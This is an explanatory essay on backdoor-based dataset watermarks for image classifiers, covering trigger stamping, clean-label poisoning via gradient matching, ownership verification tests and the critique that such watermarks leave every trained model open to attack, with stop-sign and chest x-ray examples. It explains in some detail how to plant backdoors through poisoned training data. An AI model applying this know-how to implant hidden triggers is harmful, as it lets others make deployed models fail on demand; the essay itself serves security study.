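# Harmless dataset watermarks: whether marking a training set makes models trained on it easier to attack

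## What a dataset watermark is and what "harmless" has meant

A dataset watermark is a deliberate change to some of the examples in a training set that gives any model trained on it a behaviour the dataset's owner can test for. Owners use it to prove that someone trained a model on their data without permission. Most of the work concerns labelled images. Almost from the start, researchers asked that the watermark be "harmless", but they have meant several things by the word. In the security sense, a watermark is harmless if it doesn't make models trained on the data easier to attack.

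### The owner's problem

Much machine learning research relies on image collections that anyone can download, such as ImageNet or CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes). Their licences usually allow research and teaching but forbid commercial use. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* how an owner could enforce such a licence against a company that releases a model without saying how it was trained.

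Older data-protection tools fit this case badly. Encryption shuts out the researchers the owner wants to reach. A copyright mark hidden in the pictures helps only if somebody republishes them, and an infringer publishes only the model. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide the influence of single records, requires control over the training. *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a review of dataset auditing, divides the remaining methods into intrusive ones, which change the data before release, and non-intrusive ones, which look for traces that the unchanged data left in the model. A later survey, *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), places dataset watermarks between methods that change nothing and methods that distort the data enough to block unauthorised use.

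A dataset owner who suspects that a model was trained on their data can usually only send it inputs and read its outputs. In this black-box setting, the owner sees neither the model's internal parameters nor its training set. An image classifier computes a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest one. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) distinguish between access to all of these probabilities and access to only the predicted label. In both cases, the owner controls only the contents of the dataset before release and the choice of queries afterwards, so the contents must give a model trained on them some behavior that the queries can detect.

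### Planting a behaviour

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, in small steps that each lower its error on some of the examples. The model can learn any pattern that helps predict the labels, including an artificial one. Suppose the owner of CIFAR-10 takes 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, stamps a small white square in the corner of each and relabels them all "dog". A model trained on this dataset learns to recognize ships and frogs, but also to associate the white square with "dog". It classifies ordinary images about as accurately as a model trained on the original dataset, but labels a ship "dog" if the image has the square.

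That learned link between a secret pattern and a wrong output is a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is the trigger. The share of altered examples, here 10%, is the watermarking rate. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images. The stamping itself is simple arithmetic on pixels. For an image x, a pattern t and a mask a that holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, the marked image is

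G(x) = (1 − a) ⊗ x + a ⊗ t,

where ⊗ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask of 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere gives a solid patch, and 0.2 in place of the 1 gives a faint overlay.

*Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) reduces such a scheme to two procedures. "Embed" takes the clean dataset, a trigger, a target label and a watermarking rate, and returns the dataset to release. "Verify" takes a suspect model and the same trigger and label, and returns 1 or 0. The trigger is therefore both the secret that proves ownership and an input that controls the model, and most of the argument about harmlessness starts from this dual role.

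The example is a poisoned-label watermark because the stamped ships are falsely labelled "dog". Anyone who opens the files and finds one will see that something is wrong, and may delete the altered examples before training. Clean-label watermarks keep every label true and change only the pixels, preferably too little for the eye to notice. They are harder to make work because the model can already predict the label "dog" from the real dog in the picture, so training does little to make it learn the trigger as well. Watermarks also differ in the behaviour they plant. A targeted watermark makes the model assign all triggered inputs to one chosen class, as in the example, while an untargeted one makes it spread them over various wrong classes.

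### The paired test

One suspicious output is weak evidence, since a model that never saw the dataset may also mistake a stamped ship for a dog. The owner therefore compares the model's outputs on many images with and without the stamp. In the version Li and colleagues set out for targeted watermarks, the owner picks m ordinary images from classes other than the target (they used 100) and records the probability the model gives the target class for each image, both plain and stamped. Because each image is compared with its own stamped copy, it does not matter that some images look more like dogs than others.

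Write d for the rise in that probability from the plain to the stamped version. The null hypothesis is that stamping raises it by no more than a margin τ (tau). The owner computes

t = (mean of d − τ) / (s / √m),

where s is the standard deviation of d, and claims that the model was trained on the dataset only if the resulting p-value is below a threshold such as 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true.

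Other designs use the same procedure but measure something different. For an untargeted watermark, the owner checks whether the mark lowers the probability of the true class. *Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses marked images that an unwatermarked model (one trained on the original data) gets wrong, so the owner identifies a watermarked model by its ability to classify the plain and marked versions almost equally well. More recently, *X-Mark* (2026) applies the targeted version to medical images, and *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) uses the same plain and marked queries for contrastive learning, in which a model first learns from images without labels.

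Without the margin, the test can lead to a false accusation. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, queried a watermarked CIFAR-10 model with a trigger other than the one used for its watermark. The wrong trigger lowered the probability of the true class by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.61 for the right one. With the margin τ at zero, the test on the wrong trigger gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, which would have supported a false claim. With τ at 0.1, the p-value was still only 0.005. At 0.25 it rose to 0.97, while the right trigger still gave about 10⁻¹⁴. A larger margin protects innocent developers but lets more infringers through, and the owner must judge where to set it.

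How strong does the planted behaviour have to be? Let W be the watermark success rate, meaning here the share of stamped images that the model assigns to the target class, and let β be a ceiling on the target-class probability for plain images. Li and colleagues prove that the test succeeds if

√(m − 1) · (W − β − τ) > t* · √(W − W²),

where t* is the usual critical value of the t-distribution. With 100 images, β = 0.1, τ = 0.2 and a 5% significance level, any success rate above roughly 38% is enough. An owner can therefore afford a fairly weak watermark, which leaves room for designs that give up some strength to do less damage.

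The owner's access to the model's outputs matters more. If the service returns only labels, the owner can check only whether the model assigns stamped images to the target class, and the evidence is weaker. For one model trained on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the same authors obtained a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁴ from probabilities and 0.014 from labels alone.

### Two-level optimisation and gradient matching

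Planting a behaviour is easy with false labels, because the model learns it directly from the label. An owner who keeps the labels true has to produce the effect through small changes to pixels, and finding those changes is a two-level problem. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an inner level that trains a model on the altered data and an outer level that revises the alterations based on the trained model. The problem is hard because the levels depend on each other. An alteration can be judged only by its effect on the finished model, so in principle every candidate requires a complete training run.

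*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), a paper on attacks, presents an approximation called gradient matching that needs much less computation. It works because training data affects a neural network only through gradients. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the error on that example grows fastest; training moves the weights the opposite way. The attacker, or the dataset owner, first computes the gradient that would train the model to show the desired behaviour. They then adjust the pixels of some innocent-looking examples until those examples' gradients point in nearly the same direction.

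Suppose a toy model has two weights, and the gradient for teaching it to call a stamped ship "dog" is (3, 4). An unaltered photograph of a dog, labelled "dog", has the gradient (4, −3). The two gradients are at right angles, so a training step on the photograph does not help teach the backdoor. The owner then changes the photograph's pixels slightly, and its gradient becomes (4, 3). The cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which measures how closely their directions match, rises from 0 to (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. Each training step on the photograph now also pushes the model towards calling stamped ships dogs, although the dataset contains no stamped ship and no false label.

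Real networks have millions of weights, and the method limits the change to any pixel, typically to 8 or 16 of the 256 brightness levels. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the best earlier attack took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, while theirs needed one already trained model and about one further pass. They could make a newly trained network misclassify a picture of their choice by altering 0.1% of the images in ImageNet.

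Gradient matching remains an approximation because the gradients match at one setting of the weights, while training passes through many. Watermark designers therefore match gradients, retrain their own stand-in model on the altered images, and match again. Li and colleagues ran five such rounds on CIFAR-10 for their clean-label untargeted watermark, and they report that its performance still varied a good deal from one random start to the next. Depending on the gradient chosen, the same method can teach a model to give scattered wrong answers, as in their design, or correct answers on unusually hard images, as in Guo and colleagues' design.

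### Four meanings of "harmless"

In 2020, "harmless" referred to the usefulness of the data. Li and colleagues required that models trained on the watermarked dataset perform on par with models trained on the original. Two years later, the black-box verification paper by Li and colleagues required the loss of benign accuracy to stay below a small number ζ. A backdoor meets that condition easily because it does nothing until the trigger appears. In the 2020 experiments, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. By this standard, a watermark can be harmless even if everyone who knows the trigger can control the model's output.

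The second meaning, also from 2022, responds to that. In *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, Yiming Li and colleagues (Li is first author of all three papers) asked that the watermark add no new security risk to models trained on the data. Their method scatters the wrong outputs, so an attacker can cause a wrong prediction but cannot choose which one.

Guo and colleagues objected in 2023 that nobody had defined harmlessness. They proposed measuring a watermark's harm by the number of errors the watermarked model makes on verification samples, which are the inputs the owner sends to test for the watermark. No backdoor can do well by this measure, however widely it scatters its errors, because the owner detects the watermark through those errors.

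The most recent meaning of "harmless" is stricter about predictions and puts less emphasis on attackers. In *EntropyMark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) want the watermark to raise the model's confidence in its final prediction without changing the prediction itself. They object that earlier harmless designs still affect predictions and so make the dataset less useful, an objection closer to the concern of 2020 than to that of 2022. If the watermark never changes the label, an owner who sees only labels cannot test for it, a limitation that the supplement to *EntropyMark* (2025) acknowledges.

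A watermark can be harmless in one of these senses but not in another. For example, one that corrects a model's mistakes on some images is harmless by the count of errors, but it changes predictions. Benign accuracy has almost no bearing on security because it leaves out triggered inputs. The count of errors is more informative, but it covers only the inputs the owner chose to send, and an attacker can send others. Unchanged predictions would deprive an attacker of the most obvious gain if they held for every input and no one based decisions on the confidence score.

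The security meaning of "harmless" fits the word best because the risk also falls on users who have done nothing wrong. Someone who trains on the dataset within its licence downloads the same altered files as an infringer, so if the watermark is a backdoor, both end up with it in their models.

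## The first backdoor watermark and the security objection to it

The risk to permitted users goes back to the first backdoor watermark for datasets, which Li and colleagues published in 2020. They took two attacks from the security literature, BadNets (which uses a solid stamp) and the blended attack (which uses a faint one), and changed only their purpose.

### Lines and squares on 5% of the images

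The owner first chooses a trigger with no natural connection to the target class. Li and colleagues tried a white square of 3 by 3 pixels and a black line three pixels wide. They stamped one of these on 5% of the training images (2,500 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10) and relabelled those images as class 1. Then, acting as the unauthorised user, they trained two standard image networks, a ResNet and a VGG, on the marked dataset. They queried the models with plain and stamped test images and ran the paired test.

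The experiments used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. The table gives the GTSRB results. In it, the watermark success rate is the share of stamped test images that the model assigns to class 1.

| Trigger | ResNet, benign accuracy | ResNet, watermark success | VGG, benign accuracy | VGG, watermark success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.35% | – | 97.06% | – |
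| Solid black line | 97.76% | 94.70% | 96.97% | 98.96% |
| Solid white square | 97.82% | 79.37% | 96.83% | 74.01% |
| Faint black line | 97.83% | 94.14% | 96.37% | 91.96% |
| Faint white square | 97.61% | 86.94% | 97.04% | 84.58% |

With the solid line, the ResNet lost 0.59 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary signs and assigned 94.70% of stamped signs to class 1. The line outperformed the square in every comparison, including on CIFAR-10, where the solid line reached 99.51% on the ResNet.

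Even the weakest of these watermarks was strong enough to detect. Li and colleagues set a strict margin: the stamp had to raise the probability of class 1 by more than 0.5. Under a condition the same group proved two years later, an owner with 100 query images and that margin needs a success rate of about 68% (again with 0.1 as the ceiling for plain images). The lowest rate on the traffic signs was 74.01%. The test detected the watermark in all 100 repetitions on each of the sixteen watermarked models across both datasets.

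That perfect score doesn't measure false accusations, because Li and colleagues had not run the test on an unwatermarked model. In their longer 2022 paper, they queried unwatermarked models, and also watermarked models with the wrong trigger, and got p-values of 1 in both cases.

The 2020 paper called its watermark harmless because accuracy barely fell. The same paragraph said that a trigger causes a model's predictions to be "maliciously changed", but drew no conclusion about safety from this. The longer paper still judged harmlessness by accuracy and extended the method to text, where the trigger is a word or a sentence, and to graphs, where it is a small cluster of extra connections. The triggers' success rates on text and graphs were close to 100%. But on a dataset of Reddit discussion graphs, one network's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 45.0%, which is hard to call harmless even by the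 paper's own definition.

### From proof of ownership to controllable failure

*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, also from 2022, criticizes its lead author's 2020 method, arguing that an attacker can use the planted backdoor to control what the model predicts. The argument is brief and rests on three premises.

This kind of watermark works only if it makes the model give a predictable wrong answer. If the model still classifies a stamped stop sign correctly, the owner has no evidence. A weaker watermark is still a security risk. With the milder margin of 0.2, a success rate of about 38% is enough for the owner, but a model that misclassifies more than a third of stamped signs is still open to attack.

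Anyone who knows the pattern can produce that wrong answer, because the model reacts to the pixels regardless of who sends them. The owner therefore holds a working trigger for every model trained on the data. Outsiders would have to learn the pattern first, and how easily they can do so is a separate question. An attacker can choose when the model fails and on which input, but can't choose the wrong answer, which the owner fixed when releasing the dataset.

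Finally, every model trained on the data carries the backdoor, including those of permitted users. The 2020 results support this for two quite different networks. Designers also try to make the backdoor hard for infringers to remove. In their longer paper, Li and colleagues retrained the final layers of a watermarked ImageNet model on unaltered images, and the trigger still worked more than 60% of the time. An owner would count that as robustness, but it also means that a permitted user's ordinary further training may leave the backdoor in place.

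If all three premises hold, the owner's watermark leaves every user of the dataset, honest or not, with a model that someone else can make fail at will.

For targeted watermarks, the first and third premises are hard to dispute because they describe how the method works. An owner could resist the second by keeping the pattern secret. Secrecy makes an attack less likely, but the weakness stays in the model, whose safety then depends on how well someone else guards the pattern. The owner could also give permitted users a clean copy, which might work for a dataset distributed under a contract but not for one that anybody can download.

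Later researchers took up the objection, and Guo and colleagues extended it to untargeted backdoors. In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues repeat the warning that adversaries could exploit the hidden backdoor. *HoneyImage* (2025), which proposes another way to mark a dataset, explicitly objects that the planted misclassification can hurt legitimate users.

### A stop sign with a black line

Suppose a university publishes a traffic-sign dataset with the solid-line watermark, and the target class is a speed limit of 30 km/h. A company that makes driver-assistance systems buys a commercial licence and trains a ResNet on the dataset. In the company's tests on ordinary photographs, the model is 97.76% accurate. Without the watermark, it would have been 98.35% accurate, a difference of about six signs in a thousand. The company has no clean version of the dataset to compare with, and it sells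 the system.

Someone who knows the pattern now adds the line to images of stop signs. If stop signs behave like the average sign in the 2020 experiment, the model classifies about 94.7% of them as 30 km/h speed limit signs. The attacker needs no copy of the model and no skill beyond pasting a line into a picture. The company broke no rule, and its accuracy test could not have revealed the problem because none of the test images had the line.

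The example assumes that the attacker can alter the image file. Li and colleagues stamped their triggers digitally, at an exact size and place. A strip of black tape on a real sign would look different at different distances and angles, and they did not measure the success rate of such a trigger in their experiment.

### The comparison with adversarial examples

An owner might reply that attackers can already make neural networks fail without a backdoor. They can use adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make a model misclassify them. These work even on models trained on clean data. If attackers can already make a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the watermark may add little risk.

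In an appendix, Li and colleagues distinguish their own untargeted watermark from adversarial attacks. Their main point, which also applies to targeted watermarks, is that adversarial examples take more work at the time of the attack. The attacker has to run an optimisation, either with access to the model's internals or by querying it many times, and so often cannot make one in real time. A watermark's trigger exists before the attack begins and needs no calculation. They also say that adversarial attacks require some control over the model's inputs at the time of use, but this point is weaker because somebody has to put the trigger on the input too.

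Their main point also has a gap. An attacker can search once, in advance, for a single alteration that fools the model on many images. Such a universal pattern is as fixed and ready to use as a trigger, so whether the watermark adds risk depends on how well universal patterns work on models that have no backdoor.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, measured this for a related technique, watermarks that developers plant in their own models to prove theft. Many of these are backdoors too. In an experiment on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an attacker who did not know the trigger searched for a single pattern of at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, that would cause as many errors as possible. The best pattern succeeded 2.44% of the time on unwatermarked models, compared with 83.20% and 71.04% on models with two different backdoor watermarks.

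The search works so well because the backdoor links a small pattern to a wrong class, and the attacker can exploit that link without recovering the exact trigger. For one of the two watermarks, the researchers plotted which classes the misclassified inputs were assigned to and found that inputs had become easy to push into the target class. When they aimed the attack from the watermark's source class to its target class, the success rate rose from 8.40% on unwatermarked models to 80.80% and 75.20% on watermarked models.

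The owner's reply is stronger when the attacker calculates a separate alteration for every image. Limited to changing 50 pixels, that attacker already succeeded 32.36% of the time on unwatermarked models. The two backdoors raised this to 84.76% and 72.48%, so they worsened a vulnerability that already existed.

These figures do not carry over directly to datasets. A developer who watermarks their own model controls its training and can implant a stronger backdoor than a dataset owner, who can only alter examples. But the mechanism is the same, and the success rates in the 2020 experiments show that altered examples alone can plant a strong shortcut.

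The extra risk therefore depends on the attacker. Someone with full access to an unprotected model can often fool it anyway, and the watermark saves them effort. The risk increases more from someone who has never queried the model and knows only the pattern, a black line that would mean nothing to an unwatermarked model. The pattern works immediately on the watermarked model and on others trained on the same dataset, including some that the attacker may only suspect exist.

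### Targeted designs after the objection

Researchers still propose targeted watermarks, partly because a model that assigns many stamped images to the same class was very likely trained on the marked data. It can also be harder to train a model to scatter its predictions across classes. On chest x-rays, for instance, the poisoned-label untargeted watermark had a success rate of only 22.45%, while several targeted ones reached 100%.

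Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *SSCL-BW*, keep the single target class but replace the fixed stamp. They train a second network, a generator, that adds a different faint pattern to each image. The training pursues three aims at once:

- Marked images from the target class should no longer look like that class to a stand-in classifier, so that a model trained on them has to rely on the pattern to predict the label.
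- Marked images from other classes should look like the target class.
- All the changes should be hard to see.

The owner then marks only images from the target class and keeps their true labels. To test a suspect model, the owner runs the generator on images from the other classes and measures the share that the model assigns to the target class. On CIFAR-10 this share was 97.86%, and it stayed above 92% after further training on unaltered images.

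Benign accuracy was 86.78%, compared with 92.53% without a watermark. A loss of nearly six points would be poor even by the standard of 2020, but the watermark may not account for all of it. The 92.53% is identical to the baseline in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, where Li and colleagues trained with a different optimiser.

Wang and colleagues do not discuss the risk to permitted users. They describe two parties, an owner and an unauthorised user, and ask how well the watermark is hidden and how well it resists removal. Yet they also write that the owner releases the marked dataset for legitimate use. Their design does reduce the risk somewhat, because the pattern changes from image to image, so knowing it on one image is no longer enough. An attacker would need the generator or a good imitation of it, and would have to alter image files, since a strip of tape could not reproduce the pattern.

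*X-Mark*, from February 2026, adapts this design to chest x-rays. It adds a penalty on fine detail, so the pattern survives when hospitals' large scans are shrunk for training, and steers the changes towards the parts of the image that matter most to a classifier. The paper tests the method on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 x-rays from 65,240 patients. The target label in the test is "No Finding", which means the x-ray shows no disease.

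To verify the watermark, the owner takes x-rays that do not have the label "No Finding", runs them through the generator and checks whether the suspect model now applies that label. The watermarked model did so in 100% of cases, and neither further training nor pruning (deleting parts of the network) lowered the rate. The security objection is that anyone with the generator could make the model apply "No Finding" to a sick patient's scan. The consequences in a clinic are uncertain, because the model scores every disease separately and the reported results cover only the effect on "No Finding". A system that used that label to decide which scans a radiologist reads last would clearly be at risk.

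The paper discusses neither permitted users nor this danger to patients. The ethical concern it does raise about patients is their privacy if somebody misuses the data. Two of its three authors, Junfeng Guo and Heng Huang, also worked on *Domain Watermark*, which argued in 2023 that a backdoor watermark can never be truly harmless. The new paper mentions that earlier design as a watermark that causes no misclassification, but does not explain why they went back to a backdoor.

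Their control experiment is also relevant to the comparison with adversarial examples, because marking an x-ray raised the probability of "No Finding" by 0.26 on average even in an unwatermarked model. They suspect that the pattern resembles features a chest x-ray classifier learns anyway. In the watermarked model, the rise was 0.84. An attacker with the generator would therefore have some influence over a model trained on clean x-rays, and more than three times as much over one trained on the watermarked set.

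## Untargeted watermarks: scattering the wrong answers

In *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (NeurIPS 2022), Li and colleagues responded to their own objection to targeted watermarks by spreading the trigger's errors over many classes. They designed a poisoned-label and a clean-label version.

### Prediction dispersibility

Li and colleagues measure the spread with entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a set of outcomes is. If a share pᵢ of the model's answers goes to class i, and there are K classes, the entropy is

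H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K).

It is 0 when every answer is the same and reaches its maximum, ln K, when the answers are spread equally across all K classes. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the maximum is 2.30.

Prediction dispersibility, written D_p, applies this to triggered images. The owner sorts the images by their true class, computes the entropy of the model's answers within each class, and takes the average:

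D_p = (n₁H₁ + n₂H₂ + … + n_K H_K) / N,

where nⱼ is the number of triggered images whose true class is j, Hⱼ is the entropy of the answers on those images, and N is the total number of images. The higher the value, the less an attacker can predict.

Suppose a toy model has four classes: ship, dog, frog and truck. The owner stamps the watermark on eight ship images. The model classifies four as dogs, two as frogs, one as a truck and one correctly as a ship. The shares of the predictions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is 1.21, against a maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A targeted watermark that made the model classify all eight as dogs would give an entropy of 0.

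The toy model's score is seven eighths of the maximum, yet an attacker who wants the answer "dog" gets it half the time. Entropy falls slowly as one class begins to dominate, so only values very close to the maximum mean that the attacker has little control. Averaging can also hide an attacker's control over a single class. Suppose the owner stamps four frogs as well and the model classifies every one as a dog. Their entropy is 0, and D_p for all twelve images is (8 × 1.21 + 4 × 0) / 12 = 0.81. The attacker has complete control over how frogs are classified, but the average still suggests moderate scatter.

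### Random labels on stamped images

In the poisoned-label version for CIFAR-10, the owner picks 5,000 of the 50,000 training images at random, stamps a small black-and-white square on each, and replaces its label with one drawn from the ten classes with equal probability. The draw includes the true class, so about 500 of the stamped images keep their correct label. The owner then releases the stamped images with the 45,000 untouched ones.

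In training images that contain the square, the picture is unrelated to the label, so the model's expected error is lowest when it assigns every class a probability of 10%. In practice the probabilities are never exactly equal, and the model predicts whichever class is slightly more probable for that image.

This design limits the watermark's success rate, because a random answer is sometimes right. With perfectly even scatter, the model would misclassify 90% of stamped images if there are ten classes and 98% if there are fifty. Li and colleagues point out in their supplement that a watermark therefore can't have both the highest possible dispersibility and a 100% error rate. With ten classes, if the right answer never appears, only nine remain and the entropy can't exceed ln 9 = 2.20.

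The conflict is worst when there are few classes. A medical model that outputs only "disease" or "no disease" has one possible wrong answer for each scan, so its errors can't be scattered. Random labels would make it wrong on about half the stamped scans, and an attacker would know in advance what each error would be.

### Invisible changes and a visible trigger

The clean-label version avoids false labels that could reveal the watermark. It builds on *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), an attack designed to hide the trigger during training. The attacker uses gradient matching to find faint changes to correctly labelled images that teach the model how to react to the trigger later, even though no image in the released dataset contains it.

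*Sleeper Agent* is a targeted attack that makes a model misclassify stamped images from one source class as one target class. Souri and colleagues extended plain gradient matching by altering the images with the largest gradients, which influence training most, and by retraining their stand-in model several times while adjusting the pixels. Altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images was enough to make the trained model misclassify 85% of stamped source-class images as the target class.

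Li and colleagues keep this machinery but change its goal. They choose the alterations so that the finished model, on stamped images, has the highest possible total of

L + λ · H.

Here L is the model's error on an image, defined as −ln of the probability it gives the true class. H is the entropy of the probabilities it gives for that image, and λ (lambda) weights the entropy term; they use 2. Raising L pushes the model away from the right answer, while raising H is meant to stop it from settling on one wrong answer.

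They approximate this two-level problem as follows:

1. Train a stand-in model on the original dataset.
2. Choose the training images with the largest gradients, up to 10% of the dataset.
3. Stamp the visible square on training images from one source class (airplanes, for CIFAR-10) and compute which direction of change in the weights would raise L + λH on them.
4. Adjust the pixels of the chosen images, within a small limit, until training on them with their true labels pushes the weights in that direction.
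5. Retrain the stand-in model on the altered dataset and return to step 3.

They ran this cycle five times on CIFAR-10 and three times on ImageNet. The supplement's formula for step 4 lacks a minus sign, so taken literally, it would train the model to classify stamped airplanes correctly.

The owner therefore marks the dataset with faint changes that differ from image to image, but marks the test queries with a visible square that is always the same.

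The watermark works much better when step 3 uses stamped images from only one source class. When Li and colleagues used images from all classes, the gradients pointed in too many directions for the altered images to match, and the share of stamped images that the model misclassified fell from 89.80% to 58.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.00% to 42.03% on ImageNet.

### Entropy in the probabilities and scatter in the answers

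The entropy term H stands in for prediction dispersibility, D_p, which can't be optimized directly because it gives no gradient to follow. D_p depends on which class the model ranks highest for each image, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore defined two substitutes that change smoothly, both based on the model's probabilities.

The sample-wise dispersibility, D_s, is the entropy of the probabilities on each single image, averaged over all images. The class-wise dispersibility, D_c, is the entropy of the average probabilities over all images with the same true class. D_c is closer in form to D_p, but estimating it requires many images of each class at once, and training uses small batches. The objective uses D_s because it needs only one image at a time.

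To justify the choice, they prove that D_s is never larger than D_c. The proof uses Jensen's inequality. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. Suppose a two-class model gives one image the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9). Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.69. Applying the inequality within each true class and summing over the classes gives D_s ≤ D_c.

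The supplement's proof wrongly equates the average entropy of a class with the entropy of a single image, but the conclusion is correct. The two quantities in the lemma are equal whenever the model gives the same probabilities to all images that share a true class. The lemma wrongly requires the probabilities to be the same for every image in the dataset.

Li and colleagues use the lemma to prove that the highest total sample-wise entropy any set of alterations can reach is no greater than the highest class-wise total. They conclude that an owner can raise both by maximising D_s alone. That conclusion is sound, because increasing D_s also raises the lower bound on D_c.

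Neither result covers D_p, though, and D_p is the quantity that limits an attacker. Suppose a ten-class model gives every triggered image a probability of 0.109 for "dog" and 0.099 for each of the other nine classes. D_s and D_c are then both 2.3021, almost exactly the maximum of 2.3026. But the model predicts "dog" every time, so D_p is 0, and anyone who knows the trigger can make the model predict "dog".

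Conversely, a model could be completely certain about each triggered image and still give different answers for different images. D_s would then be 0, and D_p could be at its maximum. So high entropy in the probabilities is neither sufficient nor necessary for scattered answers.

The poisoned-label version has the same gap. Its random labels train the model to give every class an equal probability, but nothing in the training prevents one class from having a tiny, constant advantage. *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) presents an untargeted backdoor for attackers and calls the purely untargeted kind "self-weakening". It also warns that a model may drift towards particular wrong classes unless the training prevents it.

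### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

To test whether the answers scatter, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet with 25,000 training images, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. They compared their two versions with five targeted watermarks. Three use false labels: BadNets (a solid stamp), the blended attack (a faint one) and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. The other two keep the labels true: *Sleeper Agent* and the label-consistent attack, which distorts images of the target class so that the model has to rely on the trigger. The watermarking rate was 10%, except for the label-consistent attack on ImageNet, where each class makes up only 2% of the images.

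The tables give the success rate for all stamped test images and for only those the model classifies correctly without the stamp. The last column compares D_p with its maximum, ln K.

CIFAR-10 (maximum D_p 2.30):

| Watermark | Benign accuracy | Success, all images | Success, otherwise correct images | D_p | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.53% | – | – | – | – |
| BadNets | 91.52% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0% |
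| Blended | 91.61% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0% |
| WaNet | 90.48% | 95.50% | 95.33% | 0.20 | 9% |
| **Untargeted, poisoned-label** | 90.59% | 92.30% | 92.51% | 2.25 | 98% |
| Label-consistent | 82.94% | 96.00% | 95.80% | 0.93 | 40% |
| *Sleeper Agent* | 86.06% | 70.60% | 54.46% | 1.01 | 44% |
| **Untargeted, clean-label** | 86.99% | 89.80% | 87.56% | 1.26 | 55% |

ImageNet subset (maximum D_p 3.91):

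| Watermark | Benign accuracy | Success, all images | Success, otherwise correct images | D_p | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.30% | – | – | – | – |
| BadNets | 65.64% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Blended | 65.28% | 88.00% | 85.37% | 0.37 | 9% |
| WaNet | 62.56% | 78.00% | 73.17% | 0.71 | 18% |
| **Untargeted, poisoned-label** | 62.60% | 82.00% | 82.61% | 2.72 | 69% |
| Label-consistent | 62.36% | 30.00% | 2.78% | 1.22 | 31% |
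| *Sleeper Agent* | 56.92% | 6.00% | 2.31% | 1.09 | 28% |
| **Untargeted, clean-label** | 59.64% | 74.00% | 60.00% | 2.40 | 61% |

For the untargeted watermarks, success means any wrong answer. For the targeted ones, the definition is unclear, because the label-consistent attack's results on CIFAR-10 don't fit the expected one, that the model predicts the target class. If the model had assigned 96% of the stamped images to one class, D_p could be at most 0.26, but the table reports 0.93. Li and colleagues either counted every wrong answer as a success for the targeted watermarks too, or measured the success rate and D_p on different images.

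The poisoned-label version works as intended on CIFAR-10. Its D_p of 2.25 matches a model choosing evenly among 9.5 classes. If the success rate and D_p were measured on the same images, with one true class, no single wrong class can have received more than about 20% of them. The tiny constant advantage that theory allows did not appear. With other trigger shapes and sizes, D_p stayed between 2.23 and 2.28.

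The clean-label version is much less convincing. Its D_p of 1.26 corresponds to an even choice among only 3.5 classes, compared with 2.7 for the targeted *Sleeper Agent*. If both figures for the clean-label version describe the stamped airplanes, as the set-up suggests, the model must have assigned between 37% and 69% of them to its most common wrong class. An attacker could find that class by submitting a few dozen stamped airplanes and reading the answers.

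The entropy term controls D_p only loosely, because D_p also depends on the trigger. With λ fixed at 2, Li and colleagues tried three trigger patterns for the clean-label version and got D_p values of 1.26, 1.11 and 1.01, the last of which equals the targeted attack's score. Among the larger trigger sizes, D_p ranged from 1.10 to 1.79, and the largest trigger caused the most errors (98%) but had the lowest D_p. Raising λ did increase D_p, which they take as a sign that sample-wise entropy is a good stand-in for it. But the tables don't include D_s for the finished models, so it is unclear whether D_p was low because the probabilities failed to spread out or because they spread out but still left one class most likely.

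The gap between 1.26 and 1.01 is small partly because *Sleeper Agent* performed poorly in this comparison. Li and colleagues altered ten times as many images as Souri and colleagues but got a lower success rate, 70.60% compared with 85.27%. They attribute the similar scores to the difficulty of getting a clean-label attack to send every image to the same class. An attack that often misses its target class ends up with scattered answers. When Guo and colleagues later repeated the comparison, *Sleeper Agent* sent 93.24% of stamped images to the target class. At that rate, its D_p could be at most 0.40. The clean-label untargeted version would then look clearly better by comparison, although its own answers would be no less predictable.

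On ImageNet, both versions fall further short of the maximum of 3.91, but that maximum is misleading because the test set has only 50 images per class. Fifty random guesses among 50 classes are unlikely to spread evenly, so a model that answered completely at random would score about 3.35. The poisoned-label version reaches about 81% of that score and the clean-label version 72%.

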